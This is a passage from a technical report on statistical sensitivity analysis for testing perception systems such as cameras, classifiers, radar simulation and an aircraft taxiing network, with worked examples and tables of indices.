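With three yes-or-no factors, the tester can compute every index exactly from the eight runs of the full factorial, whatever the probability of each factor's values, as long as the factors are independent. Continuous factors such as fog density and sun height need sampling. The usual scheme starts with two tables, A and B, each with N rows of randomly drawn conditions and one column for each of the k factors. For each factor i, the tester makes another table, A_i, by copying A and replacing its column i with column i of B. Running the system on every row of A, B and the k tables A_i takes N(k + 2) runs.

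A row of A and the same row of A_i differ only in factor i, so the difference between their outputs includes factor i's interactions. A row of B and the same row of A_i share only factor i, so any tendency of their outputs to move together must come from that factor alone. Venton and Wright recommend these estimators as the most efficient:

S_i ≈ (1/N) Σ y(B)·[y(A_i) − y(A)] / Var(Y)

T_i ≈ (1/2N) Σ [y(A) − y(A_i)]² / Var(Y)

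Suppose one row of A is a foggy night with a clean lens (miss rate 0.70) and the same row of B is a clear day with a dirty lens (miss rate 0.12). Replacing the fog value in A's row with the one from B gives a clear night with a clean lens (miss rate 0.06). This row adds 0.12 × (0.06 − 0.70) = −0.077 to the first sum for fog and (0.70 − 0.06)² = 0.41 to the second. Individual rows vary widely, so only the average over many rows approaches the true value.

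For five factors and N = 1,000, the scheme takes 7,000 runs, while a Morris study with 20 trajectories takes 120. Iooss and Lemaître repeated an estimate with N = 100,000 a hundred times on their five-input flood formula to see how much it varied, which took 70 million runs. They note that replacing random draws with evenly spread *quasi-random* sequences can sometimes cut the number of runs by a factor of ten.

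An estimated index can be below 0 or above 1. Some analysts round such values to 0 or 1, but Venton and Wright advise against this because nobody can tell from an unconverged value where the index would have settled. They recommend plotting each index against the sample size and adding samples until it levels off.

A **bootstrap** gives an interval for each index without new runs. The computer draws N rows at random with replacement, keeping all k + 2 outputs of each row together, and recalculates the indices. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each index form its interval. But the bootstrap can only reuse conditions that are in the sample. With N = 100 and the invented detector's rarer fog, there is a 36% chance that none of the 500 runs is a foggy night, in which case the interval for fog could be narrow and entirely wrong.

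Noise in the miss rates inflates Morris's μ*, and it also inflates the total-order index because that formula squares differences. If each run uses 50 fresh images and the weather is again 1% fog and 30% darkness, a factor with no effect gets a total-order index of about 0.26, close to fog's true 0.29. Venton and Wright suggest adding a dummy factor that cannot affect the output, and its score would reveal the problem here. The check is useful only when repeated runs differ, because in a deterministic simulator these formulas always give a dummy exactly zero.

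### The Fourier method

The *Fourier amplitude sensitivity test* (FAST), which chemists developed in the 1970s, gets the first-order indices from a single series of runs. It moves all factors at once, each at its own frequency, and looks for those frequencies in the output. With each range scaled from 0 to 1, factor i follows the zigzag

x_i(s) = ½ + (1/π)·arcsin(sin(ω_i·s))

as s runs from 0 to 2π, where ω_i is a whole number. If fog density goes through 11 cycles and the output also shows a strong oscillation with 11 cycles, fog is responsible. The tester decomposes the output into sine waves and adds up the variance at ω_i and its first few multiples, the *harmonics*. Dividing by the whole variance gives S_i. Interactions show up at sums and differences of frequencies, so the tester has to choose frequencies for which these do not coincide with another factor's harmonics.

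The number of runs must exceed twice the highest frequency times the number of harmonics. With four harmonics and a highest frequency of 35 cycles, that means at least 281 runs. A single series of runs gives all the first-order indices, but each total-order index needs its own series. Iooss and Lemaître warn that FAST becomes computationally heavy, unstable and biased with more than about ten inputs. FAST also handles abrupt outputs poorly. If a system fails whenever fog density exceeds the middle of its range, the output is a square wave, and four harmonics capture only 90% of its variance. The next section describes a radar study that used FAST.

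### Surrogate models and the edge of failure

When a run takes minutes or hours, the tester can fit a **surrogate model** to a limited number of runs and calculate the indices from the surrogate. One common type is *polynomial chaos*, a sum of polynomials whose coefficients give the Sobol indices directly. Another is *kriging*, also called Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between the runs and estimates its own uncertainty at every point. The usual measure of quality is

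Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true output in runs that the tester kept out of the fit, ŷ is the surrogate's prediction and ȳ is the mean. The remainder, 1 − Q², is the part of the variance that the surrogate does not explain and that is therefore missing from the sensitivity analysis.

Iooss and Lemaître fitted a kriging surrogate to 100 runs of their flood example, with the cost of the dyke as the output, and reached a Q² of 99%. The surrogate gave the river's flow rate a total index of 45.5%, compared with 48.2% from the full model. The largest gap was for riverbed roughness, at 21.0% against 25.3%. That is a good result for 100 runs, but the cost of the dyke rises smoothly, whereas perception systems can fail abruptly.

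Suppose the miss rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.90 at a fog density of 73%, and the tester has runs at 70% and 80%. A surrogate that draws a straight line between them crosses a limit of 0.5 at about 75%, so it wrongly predicts that the system is within the limit between 73% and about 75%. Extra runs between the two points would fix this, but the tester has to know they are needed.

Q² may not reveal that a surrogate misses failures. For the invented detector, with fog in 1% of conditions and darkness in 30%, the best surrogate that only adds up the effects of the factors explains 82% of the variance. But on foggy nights it predicts miss rates of 0.28 with a clean lens and 0.38 with a dirty one, when the true values are 0.70 and 0.80. If failure means a miss rate above 0.5, this surrogate predicts no failures. Foggy nights make up only 0.3% of conditions, so even a large error there lowers Q²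 only slightly.

One remedy is to choose new runs near the suspected boundary, where |ŷ − limit| / (uncertainty of ŷ) is smallest. Kriging provides both ŷ and its uncertainty. The method still depends on its first runs. If they include no foggy nights, the surrogate may predict with low uncertainty that such nights are harmless, and the search is then unlikely to sample them. Venton and Wright nevertheless prefer a surrogate with clearly stated assumptions to Sobol indices computed from too few runs to converge.

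### Indices for the failure itself

When 1% of nights are foggy, dirt accounts for 60% of the variance in the miss rate. Yet dirt never moves the miss rate across 0.5. It raises the rate from 0.06 to 0.16 on a clear night and from 0.70 to 0.80 on a foggy one. As in the earlier example of clouds and a parked van, frequent harmless changes contribute more to the variance than the rare ones that cause failures.

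Some alternatives compare whole distributions instead of variances. The *δ index* is half the average area between the output's probability density and its density once a factor is known. The *PAWN index* uses the largest gap between the corresponding cumulative curves. Venton and Wright describe both as answers to the criticism that variance cannot capture a distribution's shape. But both indices still measure a factor's effect on the entire output distribution, most of which lies on the safe side of the limit.

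Target sensitivity analysis replaces the output by an indicator Z, which is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. Hugo Raguet and Amandine Marrel, in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, show that existing measures can be adapted in this way, including Sobol indices. For "miss rate above 0.5", Z is 1 on foggy nights only. At equal odds the failure probability is ¼, so Var(Z) = ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. Knowing that there is fog raises the probability to ½, and knowing that there is none lowers it to 0. The variance between those two values is 1/16, so fog's first-order index is 1/3. Darkness has the same index, and their interaction accounts for the last third. The results for both kinds of weather are:

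| | Equal odds: first-order | Equal odds: total | 1% fog, 30% darkness: first-order | 1% fog, 30% darkness: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Darkness | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Dirt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dirt drops out in both cases. Darkness now has a first-order index of only 0.01, because learning that it is dark raises the probability of failure from 0.3% to 1%. Yet no failure would occur without darkness. This pattern is typical of rare failures that need several conditions at once. If a failure requires three independent conditions that each occur 10% of the time, each condition has a first-order index of about 0.01 and a total index of about 0.90.

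The ranking also depends on the miss rate that counts as failure. If failure meant a miss rate above 0.75, the system would fail only on foggy nights with a dirty lens. Dirt, fog and darkness would then rank equally if they were equally likely.

These indices take many model evaluations to estimate when failures are rare. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) used 600,000 points to estimate them for a test function with a failure probability of about 0.014. The leading input had a first-order index of 25%, and an input with no influence correctly got a total index of zero. On the same function, the *first-order reliability method* (FORM) ranked the inputs accurately with 39 runs. FORM finds the most probable failure point and treats the failure boundary there as flat, which was correct for this function. Raguet and Marrel consider this kind of assumption restrictive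 because it implies that each factor acts in only one direction. It doesn't hold for a camera's exposure time, which can be too short or too long.

A cheaper route uses the failures themselves. By Bayes' rule, the first-order index of Z is

S_i = [P / (1 − P)] · Var(g_i(X_i) / h_i(X_i))

where P is the failure probability, h_i the factor's distribution over all runs and g_i its distribution among failures. With 1% fog, every failure is foggy, so g/h is 100 when there is fog and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 99, P is 0.003, and the formula gives 0.30 again. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) estimates first-order indices from failure samples at almost no extra cost once a tester has collected them, but total indices only when there are few inputs. The failures also have to occur in the sample in their natural proportions, or carry weights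 that restore them, which rules out the raw log of a failure search.

Reliability engineers often use *subset simulation* to collect enough failures. The method reaches a rare failure through a series of increasingly strict limits, such as recognition within 60 m, then 40 m, then 25.55 m, and starts each stage from the worst runs of the previous one. A failure probability of 0.003 might become the product of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, each of which takes far fewer runs to estimate. This requires a graded output such as distance, because a yes-or-no output can't define the intermediate limits.

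In *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019) argue that whether a system fails may not fully describe its reliability, and they estimate two complementary measures with one procedure. In the stop sign example, a car that recognises the sign at 25 m and one that never recognises it both fail, but with very different consequences.

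### Comparing failed and successful runs

*Regional sensitivity analysis*, which Spear and Hornberger introduced in 1980 for environmental models, needs no special design. The tester takes any random sample of runs, splits it into failures and successes, and compares each factor's distribution in the two groups. The usual measure is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

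distance_i = max over x of |P(X_i ≤ x | failure) − P(X_i ≤ x | success)|

For the invented detector at equal odds, all the failures and a third of the successes occur in fog, so the distance for fog is 2/3. The distance is also 2/3 for darkness, and it is zero for dirt. With a continuous factor, the curves also show where failures and successes differ, which helps with mapping. For example, they might show that nearly all failures occur when the sun height is below 10 degrees.

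Because chance alone produces some distance, a factor needs a distance of about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level when there are 40 failures among 1,000 runs. Raguet and Marrel add that the measure is particularly unsuitable for categorical factors. Sign type and weather class, for example, have no natural order in which to accumulate probabilities. The measure can also miss interactions. In the earlier example of exposure and light, the distance is zero for both factors because each exposure and each light level is equally common among failures and successes.

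The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) takes a different approach and compares pairs of runs. Roughly, it measures whether runs that are similar in a factor also tend to be similar in their outcome. Similarity comes from a function called a kernel. For numbers, a common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²), which is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For categories, the kernel can be 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. With k as the kernel for the factor and l for the outcome,

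HSIC(X, Z) = E[k(X, X′)·l(Z, Z′)] + E[k(X, X′)]·E[l(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(X, X′)·l(Z, Z″)]

where the primes mark separate, independent runs. With suitable kernels, the result is zero only if factor and outcome are independent. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) uses a normalised version for which it cites Marrel and Chabridon (2021):

R² = HSIC(X, Z) / √[HSIC(X, X)·HSIC(Z, Z)]

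For fog and failure at equal odds, the matching kernel gives R² = 1/3, the same as the first-order index. The two are equal for any yes-or-no factor and outcome. Unlike Sobol indices, the R² values for different factors do not add up to one or separate interactions.

HSIC's main theoretical advantage is that it detects any dependence, including a factor that changes the output's spread but not its mean. This advantage disappears for a yes-or-no failure, because the failure probability describes the outcome's distribution completely. A factor with a first-order index of zero then has an HSIC of zero too, so HSIC also misses exposure and light in the example unless the tester enters them as a pair.

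HSIC still has the practical advantage of working on an existing sample, and Raguet and Marrel had samples of hundreds to thousands of runs in mind. To screen inputs, the tester can also shuffle the outcomes among the runs many times and take the p-value as the share of shuffles that give an HSIC at least as large as the real one. A p-value above 0.05 is more safely read as a failure to detect dependence, although the steam-generator study reads it as a sign of independence. With only a handful of failures, such a result may mean very little.

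### Detection curves in tube inspection

Industrial inspectors face a problem close to that of the stop sign. They send a probe through the tubes of a nuclear plant's steam generators to find worn spots, and they need to know how deep the wear must be before the probe reliably detects it. The standard tool is a *probability-of-detection curve*, which for a flaw of size a gives

POD(a) = P(signal > s | a)

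where s is the detection threshold. A perception tester could draw the same kind of curve for the probability of recognising a sign at each distance.

Le Gratiet, Browne and colleagues (2016), in *Model Assisted Probability of Detection curves*, calculated Sobol indices for a whole probability of detection curve. They simulated a tube worn in one or two spots by bars that rub against it. The inputs were the tube's thickness, each flaw's height and depth, and the gap between each flaw and its bar. Each simulation took several hours, so they ran 100 and fitted surrogate models to the results. Kriging reached a Q² of 90%. With all four of their methods, they estimated the flaw size that the probe detects with 90% probability at 0.30 or 0.305 mm.

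To rank the inputs, they asked how far the curve moves, on average, once the value of an input is known:

S_i = E‖POD(a) − POD_i(a)‖² / E‖POD(a) − POD_all(a)‖²

Here POD_i is the curve with input i known, POD_all is the curve with all inputs known, and the double bars denote the distance between two curves. The gap beside the first flaw had more influence than the gap beside the second flaw or the flaw heights. The ranking was similar for the 90% detection size. First-order and total indices differed strongly, so much of the influence came from interactions between inputs. The engineering advice was to reduce uncertainty about the first gap.

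The leading input is plausible, but the interactions need careful interpretation. The best polynomial surrogate had no interaction terms and still reached a Q² of 88%, so the signal may be nearly additive. Much of the interaction could come from the threshold, as in the earlier example of a low sun and a dirty lens.

### When fog and light go together

In the tube study, the range of each gap depends on the depth of its flaw, so the inputs are not fully independent. On the road, fog also depends on the time of day, often forming at night and thinning after sunrise. With correlated factors, the cross terms in the variance no longer vanish and the decomposition is no longer unique.

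Suppose fog and darkness are each still present half the time, but now coincide: 40% of conditions are foggy nights, 40% are clear days, and the other two combinations take 10% each. The formulas for the detector's indices then give:

| | Independent: first-order | Independent: total | Correlated: first-order | Correlated: total | Correlated: Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
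| Darkness | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Dirt | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first-order indices now add up to 1.38, so they can't be shares of the output variance. Fog's total index is smaller than its first-order index, which is impossible for independent factors. Both of fog's indices can still be interpreted. Learning that it is foggy also tells a tester that it is probably night, which raises the first-order index. The total index is lower because a tester who already knows the light level learns less from the fog. Hart and Gremaud interpret the total index as the error of the best approximation that ignores the factor, which holds whether or not the factors are correlated.

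The two-matrix scheme also fails, because it takes fog values from one matrix and light values from the other, which removes their correlation. The simplest fix is to treat fog and light as one group. If the group is independent of the remaining factors, the decomposition works again, and here the group accounts for 98% of the variance. However, the tester does not learn how to divide that share between fog and light.

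**Shapley effects**, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint profit, do divide it. Add the factors to the set of known factors one at a time, credit each with the increase in explained variance, and average over all possible orders:

Sh_i = (1/k) Σ_u [c(u ∪ {i}) − c(u)] / C(k − 1, |u|)

The sum runs over every set u of factors that does not contain i, |u| is the size of the set, C(k − 1, |u|) is the number of such sets of that size, and c(u) = Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y). Fog adds 0.68 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after darkness, so its effect is the average, 0.49. The effects of all factors add up to one.

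Shapley effects take more computation because the number of sets of factors grows from 32 for five factors to over a million for 20. The tester also needs to draw some factors given the values of others, such as fog density at a given hour. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* reports that a kriging surrogate makes the calculation practical for slow models. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) applies the effects to failures and uses importance sampling, which draws more runs from the failure region and corrects for this with weights. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) addresses larger numbers of inputs.

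A Shapley effect also does not show that a factor causes failures. Suppose a different detector misses signs only because of darkness, while fog is harmless but coincides with darkness as above. Fog alone would still explain 36% of the variance, and its Shapley effect would be half of that, 0.18. A tester with a simulator can show that the fog is harmless by removing it while keeping the scene dark.

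## Experiments on simulated scenes and altered images

A simulator lets a tester remove one suspected cause and leave everything else unchanged. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) removed a shadow in this way in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a study of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a controller steers using these estimates. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

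### An aircraft and its shadow

Fremont and colleagues ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator and drew six factors at random for each run:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two-thirds of runs, otherwise 25–100% |
| Starting point across the runway | Up to 8 m either side of the centreline |
| Starting point along the runway | 0–2,000 m |
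| Starting angle | Up to 30 degrees off the centreline |

An aircraft that starts 8 m off the line cannot meet Boeing's limit immediately. A run therefore counted as a success if the aircraft came within 1.5 m of the line in the first ten seconds and stayed there until the run ended at 30 seconds. The output measure was the margin by which the run met or missed this requirement. TaxiNet succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

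Plots of the margin against each factor showed where the failures were. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. The effect of clouds depended on the time of day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds.

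The failures on clear afternoons were puzzling because the runway was brightly lit, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. Looking through the images, the team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. The team therefore varied only the time of day under a clear sky, once with shadows and once without. TaxiNet's performance fluctuated strongly all afternoon when shadows were present, but the fluctuations disappeared when they were switched off.

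The shadow was not one of the six factors, so a Sobol analysis of the original runs would have attributed its effect to the time of day, the clouds and their interaction. That would be correct for this runway, but on a runway that points in another direction, the shadow crosses the image at different hours, and a test plan built around 2 pm might miss it.

The team also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the network, not the controller, had caused the failures. This check requires simulating the whole system. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, point out that tests of a single component scale better but miss the interactions between components.

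Fremont and colleagues also varied a tyre mark on the runway at first, but dropped it after finding that its effect was negligible. This is an informal case of factor fixing. They started rain at 25% because the simulator seemed to draw no rain below roughly that value. A tester who varied rain only from 0 to 25% would have concluded that rain was harmless, even though the images contained none.

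The team then retrained the network on new simulated images, with the same number of training images each time:

| Training images | Runs that succeeded | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the crossing, although it still typically strayed several metres there. It did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In a further experiment, the team continued training the network that had been trained on random conditions, using 20% more images. More images of random conditions raised its success rate to 85%, but images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. So even when a sensitivity analysis correctly identifies where a network fails, extra training there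 can make the network worse overall.

Retraining also made the old ranking obsolete. The network trained on random conditions performed consistently at all times of day, so time of day no longer mattered as much as it had in the first analysis.

### Rendered objects and real photographs

A year later, *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general tool for experiments of this kind. The user chooses 3D models of objects, the factors to vary and a rule for picking combinations, and the software renders the scenes and records a network's outputs. Leclerc and colleagues used it to test ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 16 kinds of everyday object.

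They first placed the objects in 20 environments at random positions, angles and sizes. Average accuracy was five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard. The background also interacted with zoom. The classifier was generally very accurate on an orange at twice the normal size, but it failed on the same enlarged orange in a sunlit mountain scene. A one-factor-at-a-time test from a favourable baseline would have missed this interaction.

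To learn what makes a background difficult, they rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier was most accurate against skies, fields and mountains and least accurate indoors and in cities. Its accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. But it recognised this mug in only 13.4% of easy views on plain white, so the results are a weak basis for general conclusions about backgrounds.

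Texture had the largest effect. When Leclerc and colleagues covered objects in the skins of animals such as zebras and crocodiles, accuracy fell by 90–95% on images that the classifier had previously classified correctly. A tester who ranked the factors by effect size would probably put texture first, even though people almost never photograph objects like a crocodile-skin teapot. This result is useful for understanding the network but not for deciding which conditions to test within its operational design domain.

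Leclerc and colleagues reported each factor's effect separately and did not compute an overall ranking. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, did. They rendered 5,000 images of each object, tested 20 classifiers on objects from 100 classes, and used regression to relate failures to nine factors:

- camera distance, elevation, azimuth (the direction from which it views the object) and roll
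- the light's elevation, azimuth and power
- the background's hue and saturation

Camera distance and elevation had the most influence on failures for nearly every classifier, however accurate it was on ordinary photographs. The ranking of the other factors varied. Recent convolutional networks and transformers, two kinds of neural network, resembled each other more than they resembled older designs.

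Distance ran from 1 to 8 units. An object's image is an eighth as wide at 8 units as at 1 and covers a sixty-fourth of the area, so the high rank of distance is unsurprising. The background varied only in colour. *MAPS* therefore could not detect the effect of clutter that Leclerc and colleagues found, and a low rank for its background factors would not show that backgrounds are harmless. A regression can also fit only the patterns that its terms allow. With a single straight-line term, a factor that does most harm in the middle of its range can score close to zero.

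Experiments on rendered scenes are useful only if real images give similar results. Leclerc and colleagues checked this by building a virtual copy of a real studio. For each of several objects, they picked five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, recreated them in the studio and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Because half the chosen renderings were failures, this figure would have been 50% if results on the photographs were unrelated to results on the renderings.

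Even with 85% agreement, the mismatches could distort a ranking because they were not evenly spread. Random flips in 15% of outcomes would shrink every difference in miss rate to 70% of its simulated size and leave the order of the factors unchanged. But outcomes for metal objects, such as the hammer and drill, tended to agree less often than those for objects with simpler surfaces. A ranking that included material would therefore be less trustworthy than one limited to, say, distance and angle.

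*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports a similar check on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Researchers recreated 53 rendered car interiors in a real vehicle, using three volunteers and a baby doll, and found high agreement between the two. One exception was a black seat belt, which a model could overlook in the rendered image because its colour blended in. The agreement supports the realism of the rendered images, but the study was a search for failures and does not rank the factors.

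### Faults planted on purpose

Few perception studies use the designs from the earlier sections. Most of the 32 simulator studies that Zhong and colleagues collected in 2021 used search algorithms to find failures. A literature search for newer work found one study that computes Sobol indices for conditions such as brightness and tilt, and none that applies Morris screening to camera or lidar conditions, but the search was too small to show that none exists. For vision-language models, the question is also a factor. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment that varies an object's shape and the guidance in the prompt while keeping colours, textures and background fixed.

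The true ranking of the factors that make a real network fail is unknown. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) therefore planted known faults in a classifier, so that a ranking could be checked against them. The training images showed simple shapes that varied in size, orientation and position. Each shape appeared only at certain horizontal positions, so the classifier could learn to judge the shape by its position. The images also covered only a few of the 40 orientations. Sarkar then tested the classifier on 5,000 images from a balanced set, in which every combination could occur.

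For each factor, Sarkar computed an F statistic, which divides the variance of the classifier's error between the factor's levels by the variance within them. An F near 1 means no detectable effect. But F also depends on the number of levels, so it is not a share of the variance. The conversion is

share = F·(m − 1) / [F·(m − 1) + n − m]

where m is the number of levels and n the number of images. If the analysis kept every level separate, the results are:

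| Factor | Levels | F | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | 8% |
| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | 27% |
| Size | 6 | 5.8 | 0.6% |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | 0.9% |

Shape has by far the largest F, but orientation explains over three times as much of the variance. Orientation is one of the two planted faults, so the analysis clearly found one of them.

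The test detects horizontal position, the other planted fault, only weakly. Its effect is statistically significant, but its F is lower than that of size, where no fault was planted. This is probably because Sarkar tested one factor at a time for differences in the mean error. A classifier that judged shape purely by position would be right about one shape in three at every position, so its mean error would be the same everywhere. The fault lies almost entirely in the interaction between shape and position, as in the earlier example of exposure and light. Sarkar acknowledges that cases with many interactions may require analysing several factors together.

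The paper also recommends fractional factorial designs. Its example is a design with eight runs for five two-level factors, which it describes as resolution IV. Eight runs with five factors give resolution III at best, which confounds main effects with pairwise interactions. The experiments did not depend on this design, since the first used thousands of test images and the second used 400.

Training on images chosen to fix the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, while training on the same number of images drawn at random from the balanced set raised it to 82.4%. Sarkar treats the second figure as an ideal reference because developers can't usually sample every condition evenly. But they often can in a simulator, and the TaxiNet results also suggest that broad coverage is hard to improve on.

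In the second experiment, which used rendered scenes, Sarkar added a penalty to stop the network from relying on the background and the direction of the light. The F statistic for camera angle then rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar calls this *sensitivity transfer* and suggests that the network had switched to other cues. But the network's score had risen from 0.948 to 0.998 out of 1, leaving little error to explain, so camera angle may simply account for a large share of a very small variance.

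### A simulated radar

A sensitivity analysis can also examine the simulator itself. Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2020), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing*, wanted to know which radar effects a simulation has to reproduce in detail, because detailed radar simulations are slow. At a test site, they recorded a car driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. They then recreated the drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and calculated the strength of each echo relative to the noise:

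SNR = P_t·G²·λ²·σ / [k_B·F_n·B_n·T₀·(4π)³·R⁴·L]

Here P_t is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain, λ the wavelength, R the distance and σ the radar cross-section, which measures how strongly the car reflects. F_n is the noise figure, which describes the receiver's own noise, B_n is the noise bandwidth and L is the system loss. The remaining two symbols are constants. The simulation converts the SNR into a probability that the radar detects the echo.

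They varied six parameters with the Fourier method (FAST) in 390 runs:

| Parameter | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of added noise | 0 dB | 8 dB |
| Offset in detection probability | −5 | 5 |
| Maximum antenna gain | 10 dB | 25 dB |
| Noise figure | 10 dB | 20 dB |
| System loss | 0 dB | 20 dB |
| Mean radar cross-section | −10 dBsm | 10 dBsm |

A clustering algorithm grouped nearby radar detections and returned the centre of each group. The output measure was the distance between the centre computed from simulated detections and the centre computed from real ones. Ngo and colleagues analysed the smallest, mean and largest distance over each drive.

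No parameter dominated in any of the three analyses. The noise figure and the added noise each had a first-order index of about 10–20%. The total-order indices were much higher than the first-order ones, so Ngo and colleagues concluded that no parameter could be neglected. System loss scored relatively high for the mean and largest distances, and they suspected that its upper bound of 20 dB was too high.

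The radar equation supports their suspicion. In decibels, its products become sums, so one decibel of loss has the same effect on the SNR as one decibel of noise figure, but loss has twice the range. Gain is squared in the equation, so its 15 dB range moves the SNR by 30 dB. If all four parameters in the equation vary uniformly, gain causes 50% of their combined variance in the SNR (in decibels), loss and cross-section 22% each, and the noise figure 6%. Testers can work out this part of the ranking from the table of ranges before running anything.

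The high total-order indices may be partly an artefact of random noise. The 390 runs come to 65 per parameter. If each parameter had its own series of 65 runs and the analysis used four harmonics, that parameter's highest possible frequency was 8 cycles, and the output contained 32 frequencies. The first-order index adds up the variance at four of them (8, 16, 24 and 32), while the total-order index usually includes everything except frequencies 1 to 4. Random noise spreads evenly over all 32, so it would give even a parameter with no effect a first-order index of about 0.125 and a total-order index of about 0.875. The simulation is partly random, since it adds noise and detects echoes only with a certain probability. Repeating some runs with identical settings would show how much of the apparent interaction is noise.

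The output measured disagreement between simulation and reality, so even accurate indices would not show what makes a radar miss cars. A high index for antenna gain, for example, would mean that the simulation needs a good antenna model. Ngo and colleagues also deliberately left out factors that depend on the scene. To study the perception system, a tester would fix the sensor model at its most realistic settings, vary the weather and traffic, and count the missed cars.

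To help testers choose a sensor, *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Configuration Impact on Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2025) proposes running a trajectory-prediction model first on the true positions of objects and then on data from sensors with different settings, such as range or resolution. The change in prediction error shows how each setting affects the prediction. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tests settings in the perception software instead. It presents a defence against mirrors that cause lidar errors and varies each of 55 design parameters alone, from half to twice its value. This one-factor-at-a-time test shows how precisely developers must tune the software, but not which road conditions make it fail.

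### Altered photographs

Researchers can also degrade an existing photograph, which takes less work than rendering a scene. The best-known benchmark of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. As Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024) describe in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, it applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and altered contrast, one at a time and at five levels of severity.

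In this report's terms, ImageNet-C is a one-factor-at-a-time design with 75 degraded conditions and a clean baseline. Its five levels per corruption improve on a two-level design because they show whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses at some point. But each degraded image has only one corruption, so the benchmark covers 76 of the 6¹⁵ (about 470 billion) possible combinations of 15 corruptions at six levels, including "none".

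Rankings from ImageNet-C also depend on how its designers set the five severity levels. Blur and noise have no common unit, so a network that loses more accuracy at level three of blur than at level three of noise is shown only to be more sensitive to that amount of blur than to that amount of noise. Different severity scales could reverse the order.

Drenkow and colleagues object that real corruptions occur in combination. In dim light, a photographer can open the aperture, which makes the depth of field shallower; lengthen the exposure, which adds motion blur; or raise the gain (the ISO setting), which adds noise. All three problems can appear in one picture, and reducing one often makes another worse.

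Drenkow and colleagues generated images with several corruptions at once. They used a diagram to specify which factors influence which others, drew a severity for each corruption from the resulting joint distribution, and applied the corruptions to a photograph one after another. The corruptions include four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and changes in contrast, brightness, saturation and resolution. They found that a network's robustness to one factor depends heavily on how the factors are related in the chosen setting, which is a serious problem for any ranking based on isolated corruptions.

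The order of the corruptions also matters. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 9 grey levels and the blur averages each pixel with its eight neighbours. Applying the blur after the noise cuts the standard deviation to 3, while applying it before the noise leaves it at 9. In a real camera, defocus occurs in the lens and noise in the sensor, so the blur should come first. A tester who applies the noise first will underestimate the damage that noise does in blurred images.

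Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, went beyond isolated corruptions by computing Sobol indices. Their classifier inspects photographs of welds for defects. They took one photograph and altered it 1,000 times, multiplying its brightness by a factor between 0 and 2, rotating it by up to 30 degrees and tilting it by up to 20. Then they calculated the indices with a polynomial chaos surrogate. Adding up the interactions in their table gives the total-order indices:

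| Factor | First-order | Total-order |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Rotation | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Interactions account for 35% of the variance, and nearly half of that comes from brightness and tilt together.

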